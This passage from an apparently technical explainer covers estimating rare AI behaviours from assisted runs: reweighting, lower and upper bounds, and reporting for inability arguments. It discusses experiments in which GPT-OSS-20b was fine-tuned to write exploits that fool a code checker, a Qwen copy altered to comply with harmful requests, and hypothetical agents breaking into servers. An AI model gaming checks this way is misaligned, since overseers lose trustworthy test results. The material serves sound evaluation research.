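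The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned it on examples of exploits and saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points in training. They measured the true exploit rate on kinds of exploit that were not in the training examples, with 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints and three at the late ones.

The help consisted of the first words of the model's reasoning, written by a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b called the donor. The researchers fine-tuned the donor on problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When they then let it reason before answering, it still produced exploits about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually showed the intention to do so. Because the fine-tuning didn't train the reasoning directly, the researchers hoped it would still read like the original model's. They call the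 method reasoning interpolation.

The model under test received the opening of the donor's reasoning and wrote the rest itself. A successful run therefore had the weight

w = (tested model's probability of the opening) / (donor's probability of the opening).

The denominator is less than 1 because the donor could have written many different openings, whereas it would be 1 if an evaluator always supplied the same text. In this design, the help already stops early, sometimes after only five words.

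For comparison, the researchers also took openings from a fine-tuned copy of Qwen 3 8B, which is from a different model family. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write reasoning that leads to the exploit, and took openings from that. The next table shows how probable these openings were for the tested model at the first checkpoint and how often they led to an exploit.

| Source of the opening | Log-probability, 5 words | Exploit rate, 5 words | Log-probability, 100 words | Exploit rate, 100 words |
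|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Donor from Qwen 3 8B | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

Five-word openings from the two donors produced exploits almost equally often, but the tested model assigned about three trillion times as much probability to the openings from its own copy. Longer openings from that copy produced more exploits but were far less probable, partly because of their length. Short openings generally gave higher estimates if they led to any exploits, but the early checkpoints sometimes produced exploits only with long ones.

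### Estimates that were too low, then too high

The next table compares the estimates from the same-model donor with the measured exploit rates.

| Checkpoint | Estimate | Measured rate | Estimate divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.2 |
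| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were about two to five orders of magnitude too low. They were also erratic. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of a thousand while the measured rate rose by half. The early estimates typically rested on one to ten successful runs each, with very unequal weights. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is imprecise because it comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but this can't explain an error of five orders of magnitude.

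At the last three checkpoints, the estimates were above 1. This can happen if the tested model is much more likely than the donor to write some of the openings, which gives those runs large weights. The denominators were also slightly wrong, because the researchers used only openings from donor runs that ended in an exploit but computed the donor's probability as though they had used all its runs. On a subset of problems, they found that the error changed the result by at most a quarter, so it doesn't explain an estimate four times too high.

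For four more complicated kinds of exploit, the tested model produced no exploits before checkpoint 25, so there was no measured rate to compare with the earlier estimates. At checkpoint 25 the estimate was 0.0008 and the measured rate was 0.001, a much better match. EleutherAI give this match little weight, because estimates for all kinds of exploit began to approach the measured rates around then.

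The researchers found a likely explanation by reading the reasoning that led to the unaided exploits. They searched it for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 6, the reasoning behind three of the four exploits contained no such word. At checkpoint 15, the same was true of 62.5% of 56 exploits. By checkpoint 44 this had fallen to 17% of 192, and the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning. The donor, by contrast, often began to discuss the exploit within its first four words.

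Early in training, the model mostly reasoned in an ordinary way and wrote code that happened to fool the checker. The openings instead led it to exploit the checker deliberately, which it hardly ever did unaided. In terms of the two-route example, the help made route A common, while most unaided successes came by route B. A better donor of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the mistake was assuming that a model reasons about an exploit before carrying it out. An expert who prefills an agent's plan makes a similar assumption about how the agent will succeed.

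### The trend as an early sign

The early estimates were wrong, but their rise over time was informative. The researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. The rate exceeded 10% in six of the 16 cases, each of which was one kind of exploit in one training run.

They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

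| Basis for the prediction | AUC, earlier cut-off | AUC, later cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from the same-model donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from the Qwen donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Openings from Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The method in the last row is close to scoring a golden solution, and it did no better than chance. The same-model donor gave a perfect ranking at the later cut-off, perhaps because deliberate exploits became more probable throughout training, even while most exploits were still accidental.

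However, the test was easy because only two of the ten negative cases came from the model trained on exploits, and the rest came from training on unrelated material. The slope therefore had to separate training that taught exploits from training that did not. Developers would want to know whether a single reinforcement learning run will produce exploits, possibly of a kind nobody has thought to monitor. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning because it was cheaper and more predictable, and considers the question open for reinforcement learning.

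### Extrapolating between two models

Logit Path Extrapolation does not use importance weights. It requires a second version of the model in which the rare behaviour is common. Its developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy of that model altered to stop refusing harmful requests. At each token, they blended the scores from which the two models compute their token probabilities. A number α sets the blend, from 0 (only the altered copy) to 1 (only the original).

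Researchers sampled replies at values of α where the model complied with a request often enough to measure the rate. The logarithm of the compliance rate was close to a straight line in α wherever the rate was below 50%. They fitted a line to those points and extended it to α = 1, where the original model complies too rarely to measure directly.

The test used requests that the original model had not complied with in 100 attempts. Each method had to distinguish requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. Extrapolation ranked the requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies, and better than importance sampling.

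This comparison used a basic version of importance sampling, in which the altered copy wrote the entire reply. It did not use the fitted settings that Angell and colleagues use. Ranking requests is also easier than estimating their rates, because a method that puts every rate ten times too low still ranks the requests perfectly.

Extrapolation has no weights that could become extreme over a long reply, but it can still be biased because it assumes the line stays straight beyond the last measured point. If an altered copy makes route A common and leaves route B rare, all the measured points reflect route A, and in the two-route example the line would end near one in a million instead of one in 100,000. An evaluator who helps an agent with a hint could try the same method by blending the model's scores with and without the hint, but would face the same risk.

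### Weighted ensembles on the same tasks

The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues also avoids token ratios, because it has no proposal. They compared it with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with the method of Angell and colleagues on the toxic children's story, whose true rate was about 1 in 80,000. Each method had 14,336 samples per estimate, and they repeated the test 40 times. The last row of the table is calculated from the true rate.

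| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate | Share of estimates equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 0.000014 | 0.000043 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues | 0.000017 | 0.000037 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, one of the best versions | 0.000013 | 0.000020 | 2.9% |
| Plain sampling | 0.000012 | 0.000029 | 84% |

The weighted ensemble was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The two methods that used a proposal had a larger standard deviation than plain sampling would have had, even though about 45% of their samples contained the event. The averages are weak evidence of which method is more accurate, because with such a large spread even the average of 40 estimates could easily be a quarter or a half away from the truth by chance.

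On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples, the weighted ensemble was again closest to the reference rates in the three categories that Liu and colleagues highlight. In the disinformation category, for example, the reference rate was 2.6%, and the estimates were 2.2% from the weighted ensemble, 1.8% from the method of Angell and colleagues and 1.2% from twisted sequential Monte Carlo. But there were only five repetitions, and at a rate of 2.6% plain sampling would have been about as precise as the weighted ensemble. The proposal fitted by the method of Angell and colleagues produced harmful replies in 2.3% of samples, no more often than the original model, so it can't have been a strong example of that method.

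Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the definition of the event after sampling. They lowered the toxicity threshold for another story, which raised the true rate from 0.00004 to 0.0003, and reused the old samples. Both methods that used a proposal gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The best versions of the weighted ensemble were within about 2% of the true rate. A similar change for an agent might be a grader that starts to accept stolen credentials as well as full control of a server. Assisted runs that aimed at full control would contain few of the newly accepted successes.

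However, the best versions of this method need access to the model's internal activations, though a version that uses only the event's score also works. With an agent, the evaluator would have to copy the state of the whole environment each time the method copies a partial run. The gain over plain sampling was modest, and the rarest events in these tests were far more common than the one-in-a-billion events that Yang and colleagues estimated. Because the original model writes every token, the method can only make more attempts from the partial runs that have come closest to a very unlikely decision, and can't make the decision itself more likely.

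## What a reweighted estimate can support in an inability argument

A developer makes an inability argument when it justifies releasing a model by claiming that the model can't carry out some dangerous task. The argument needs an upper bound on the unaided success rate μ, to show that it is below some acceptable level. Assisted runs are much better at providing a lower bound. If the agent succeeds in ways it could plausibly have found alone, that is evidence that μ isn't tiny. A lack of such successes is weaker evidence that μ is small, because the help may have led the agent away from the routes it would have taken alone.

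### A lower bound for any kind of help

An importance sampling estimate is never negative, and it averages to μ. It therefore can't often be far above μ. If it exceeded 20μ in more than 5% of experiments, those experiments alone would push the average above μ. This is a case of Markov's inequality, and it means that with 95% confidence

μ ≥ 0.05 × estimate.

*Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter, 2012) uses this argument for models that link many uncertain quantities. The bound holds for any proposal and any number of samples, even one, but it may be far from the true value.

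For the hinted agent that succeeded in 12 of 40 runs, the estimate was 0.001, so μ is at least 0.00005. In the two-route example, most experiments give a lower bound of one in 20 million, which is true but uninformative because it is 200 times lower than μ. About one experiment in a thousand gives a bound 45 times higher than μ, which is within the 5% allowance for false bounds.

The argument only requires that the estimate be, on average, no higher than the agent's unaided success rate μ. So it also works for methods that leave out some successes, such as using a fixed prefilled opening or having an expert reject mistakes the agent could have corrected. It fails for methods whose estimates are too high on average, such as using K/N when the expert always takes the best continuation.

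An evaluator can often get a tighter bound by choosing a weight t before the experiment and counting the successes that weigh at least t. Since each of these contributes at least t,

μ ≥ t × (probability that an assisted run succeeds with weight at least t).

With t = 0.003, all 12 successes count. The ordinary 95% lower bound for 12 successes in 40 runs is 18%, so μ is at least 0.0005, ten times the Markov bound.

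Repeating the whole experiment also helps. Gogate and colleagues show that, for 95% confidence, an evaluator with k independent estimates can divide the smallest by the k-th root of 20 instead of by 20. With three experiments, the divisor is 2.7. But an evaluator who tries ten kinds of help and quotes only the highest estimate has to divide it by about 195.

### Why no such upper bound exists

Suppose agent 1 can break into a server only through a flaw in its website, and does so once in a million unaided runs. Agent 2 is the same, except that in 1% of its unaided runs it gets in with a password it finds in an old mail archive. A hint about the website stops agent 2 from searching the archive, so a hundred hinted runs look the same for both agents and have almost the same weights. Any formula that computes an upper bound from those runs therefore gives almost the same bound for both agents.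 To be correct for agent 2, the bound must be at least 1%, which is too high to be useful for agent 1.

The failed runs provide only slight evidence of the difference. If the evaluator scores them too, the average weight across all runs is 0.99 for agent 2 instead of 1, but weights in long runs vary far too much for the evaluator to detect this gap.

*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) describes the same asymmetry in statistics. It estimates the probability that a model gives to a set of data, which is a sum over a vast number of possible hidden causes, much as μ is a sum over successful runs. Finding some causes that contribute a lot is enough for a lower bound, but an upper bound would require showing that nothing else contributes.

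Engineers who test driving software have obtained guarantees by assuming that if one outcome is a failure, so is every outcome that is at least as extreme in every respect. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) makes this assumption, so each safe outcome rules out failures among all the milder ones. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to certify bounds on the failure probability. Even when the assumption holds, the cross-entropy method can give an estimate that is too low with no sign of error. An agent's runs have no comparable order, because no text is more extreme than another in every respect, and changing one word of a command can turn a success into a failure.

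### Keeping a share of unaided runs

The standard protection against missed routes is a defensive mixture, in which a fixed share α of the runs gets no help at all. The weight of a successful run is then

w = p/(αp + (1 − α)q) ≤ 1/α.

The variance of the estimate is at most μ/(αN), which is about the variance of plain sampling with αN runs. In the worst case, the estimate is therefore about as precise as one from the unaided runs alone.

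The same limit applies to the upper bound. If the help never leads the agent to a particular route to success, only the unaided runs can reveal that route. The next table applies the exact form of the rule of three to 3,000 runs in which no unaided run succeeds.

| Share of unaided runs | Unaided runs | Largest possible weight | 95% upper bound on missed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 100 | 9.5% |
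| 10% | 300 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 3,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

If only 10% of the 3,000 runs are unaided, the upper bound is ten times higher than if all of them were. The 2,700 assisted runs make the estimate for the covered routes more precise but don't reduce this bound. Unaided runs take none of the expert's time, so an evaluator who needs an upper bound should do as many as the computing budget allows.

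Mixing at every token, as Angell and colleagues do, offers much weaker protection, because the weight of a run of T tokens can be as high as (1/α)^T. Even if the original model has a 90% share at each token, the limit for 1,000 tokens is about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Keeping the limit at 10 would require a 99.8% share. A defensive mixture protects better because it leaves whole runs unaided, whereas with mixing at every token, the chance that the original model writes all T tokens is only α^T.

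### Assumptions that could support an upper bound

An evaluator who wants a tighter upper bound on the unaided success rate μ than the unaided runs provide has to argue that the help covers the agent's main routes to success. One way is to list every route and design help for each. If the listed routes account for a share c of the unaided successes, μ is the estimate divided by c. A complete list has c = 1. In the two-route example, a hint that covers only the website flaw has c = 0.1.

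The objection is that agents find routes nobody listed, which made milestone estimates too low even on tasks chosen because their steps seemed to follow a fixed order. A cautious guess at c may not help. At the first checkpoint in EleutherAI's experiment, assuming that the openings covered at least 1% of the exploits would have given a ceiling of 0.0000003, about a thousand times lower than the measured rate.

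Several experts could list routes separately, and the overlap between their lists could be used to estimate how many routes are missing. Suppose one expert lists eight routes, another lists six, and four are on both lists. If the experts work independently, the second has found half of the first one's routes, so she has probably found about half of all routes. That suggests there are 12 routes, two of which are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures in the same way. But experts who learned from the same textbooks tend to overlook the same routes, which makes the estimated total too low. They may also all miss routes that are natural only for a language model. The calculation also ignores how probable each route is, and the two missing routes could account for most of μ.

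Estimates from hints, prefilled text and expert choice could all be about one in a million and all be wrong, even though agreement between different kinds of help seems more convincing. Grosse and colleagues report that seemingly very different algorithms can give nearly the same value with high confidence and still be far from the truth. If one expert wrote the hints and prefilled text and chose the continuations, all three probably favour the same plan.

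Disagreement between estimates from different kinds of help is more informative than agreement. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate is at least ten times too high in at most 10% of experiments, but there is no such limit on how often it is ten times too low. If runs with two kinds of help give estimates of one in a million and one in 10,000, the evaluator should usually take the higher estimate more seriously and find out which routes to success produced it.

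### Rankings and alarms

An estimate that is far too low can still be useful for comparing models. If two models get the same expert help, and the assisted runs include only the kinds of success that make up a tenth of each model's unaided success rate, both estimates will be ten times too low but their ratio will be right. A developer could then see that a new model is five times as likely to succeed unaided as its predecessor, without knowing either model's actual success rate.

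This works only if the bias stays the same. If the new model has learned a way to solve the task that the expert's help doesn't cover, its success rate can rise a hundredfold while the estimate hardly changes. Højmark and colleagues found that the expert best-of-N estimates correlated little with the true success rates on their ten tasks, and they consider the method unreliable for safety decisions. Their test compared tasks, so it doesn't show whether the method can rank models on a single task.

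Raising an alarm requires less than supporting an inability argument. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if μ exceeds one in 10,000. A single estimate above 0.002 is enough to trigger them, because 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001. With three independent experiments, the smallest estimate need only exceed 0.00027. If the expert help missed most routes to success, μ is higher than the estimate suggests, so the alarm still stands. A low estimate doesn't cancel the alarm, because missed routes could explain it.

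### Checking the method where the true rate is known

An evaluator can test the whole procedure on tasks that the agent sometimes solves alone. The evaluator measures μ with plain sampling, has experts provide the usual help without seeing the unaided successes, and compares the reweighted estimate with the measured μ. A mismatch is enough to reject the procedure, as it was for expert best-of-N.

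The evaluator can also use the unaided successes to explain a failure, by scoring each one with the help in place. If the help makes many of them far less probable, it doesn't cover the routes the agent takes. In the two-route example, nine out of ten unaided successes would have a weight of 0.9, about 800,000 times the weight of a typical assisted success.

The obstacle is that measuring μ takes many runs, about 10,000 to measure even a 1% success rate to within 10%. The reference values are imprecise even for short answers. When Angell and colleagues saw ten harmful answers in 10,000, the 95% interval for the true rate ran from 0.05% to 0.18%. Yang and colleagues could check probabilities down to one in a billion only because they chose events whose probabilities can be computed almost directly from the model's next-token probabilities. The references were harder to compute even for events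 that required three particular words, because the later words count only after the earlier ones have appeared. We can't tell from next-token probabilities whether an agent will eventually break into a server.

A method that works for common events may fail for rarer ones. In EleutherAI's experiment, a developer who tested the method only when 6.6% of attempts were exploits might have accepted it and multiplied its estimates by five to correct them. At the first checkpoint, where exploits were about 200 times rarer, the corrected estimate would still have been about 20,000 times too low.

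There are also more general reasons for caution. Rarer successes usually need stronger help, which takes the agent further from its unaided behaviour. If the agent often solves a task, experts may already know how agents solve it, but nobody has seen an unaided success on the task that matters.

Grosse and colleagues test their estimators on data simulated from the model itself, where they know the hidden causes. An evaluator could do something similar by letting the agent run unaided and choosing something unusual it happens to achieve as the task. That run is an unaided success at a rare task, so the evaluator can check whether expert-assisted sampling would have been reasonably likely to produce it. However, what an agent achieves by accident may have little in common with a deliberate attack, and Grosse and colleagues say that even their simulations give only a rough indication of accuracy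 on real data.

### Scoring estimators when underestimates cost more

A comparison of estimators also depends on how much each kind of error costs. For a dangerous capability, reporting one in a million when the truth is one in 1,000 is usually worse than the reverse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score for which the evaluator sets this difference in advance. The cost of an estimate m when the true rate is μ is

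μ^(a−2) × ∫ |t − μ| / (t + ε)^a dt,

where the integral runs over all values t between m and μ. The exponent a controls how much more an underestimate costs, and the small constant ε keeps the cost finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes a tenfold error cost about the same whether the event is common or rare. The next table gives the costs with ε set to zero.

| Exponent a | Cost of an estimate ten times too high | Cost of an estimate ten times too low | Ratio |
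|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 | 100 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods, about 2 for overseeing ordinary products, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. For these audits, they also suggest giving extra weight to the rarest events.

They applied the score to Wu and Hilton's test with random prompts, using three small models. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest events. Of the two methods that used the models' internal activations, one usually overestimated, while the other was less biased but had more scattered errors. With a = 1.5, the less biased method did better on two models and equally well on the third. With a = 2, the method that overestimated did better because its bias made it less likely to underestimate, which the score penalizes more heavily.

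The reference values limit what such a test can show. At a probability of one in a billion, each reference is based on about four observed events and has a standard error of 48%. Weighting the rarest events more heavily therefore increases the influence of the least reliable references.

Yang and colleagues treat zeros more harshly, counting each as an infinite error. They report the error that 95% of estimates stay within, so a method fails if more than 5% of its estimates are zero.

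A heavy penalty for underestimates is no reason to inflate an estimate, because Parulekar and Liu's score is "proper", meaning that an honest best estimate has the lowest expected penalty whatever the value of a. But an honest estimate has to include doubts about coverage. Suppose an evaluator gets a reweighted estimate of one in a million and believes there is a 10% chance that a missed route brings the true rate to one in 1,000. The best single estimate is then the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the reweighted estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the evaluator's judgement about missed routes.

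### What to report

Parulekar and Liu describe their own estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds on harmful behaviour. A reader can treat a reweighted estimate in the same way if the evaluator reports:

- the exact unaided policy, including the model version, prompt, scaffold, sampling settings and turn limit;
- the number of unaided runs and how many succeeded;
- every kind of help tried, with the number of assisted runs, including failures and abandoned experiments;
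- the successes and their weights, grouped by route, and whether the evaluator fixed the settings before the final runs;
- the results of tests on tasks with known success rates, and how common success was on those tasks;
- the reasons for believing that the help covers the agent's main routes.

The bounds should appear next to the estimate, with what each bound depends on. Suppose all 300 unaided runs fail, and the estimate from the full mixture of 3,000 runs is 0.00002.

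| Figure | Value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 95% lower bound on μ | 0.000001 | Correct weights |
| Estimate of μ | 0.00002 | Also help that covers the main routes |
| Estimate if the help covers a tenth of the successes | 0.0002 | Also that share being right |
| 95% upper bound on μ | 0.01 | The 300 unaided failures |

If the developer's limit is one in 1,000, the estimate is one-fiftieth of the limit, but the upper bound is ten times the limit. About 3,000 unaided runs that all failed would support the claim without any assumption about coverage. Otherwise, the evaluator should state how poor the coverage would have to be for the claim to fail. Here the claim would fail if the estimate captured less than 2% of the true success rate, since 0.00002/0.02 = 0.001. That margin may be too small, because at each of the first three checkpoints in EleutherAI's experiment, the estimate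 was about 2% of the measured rate or less.
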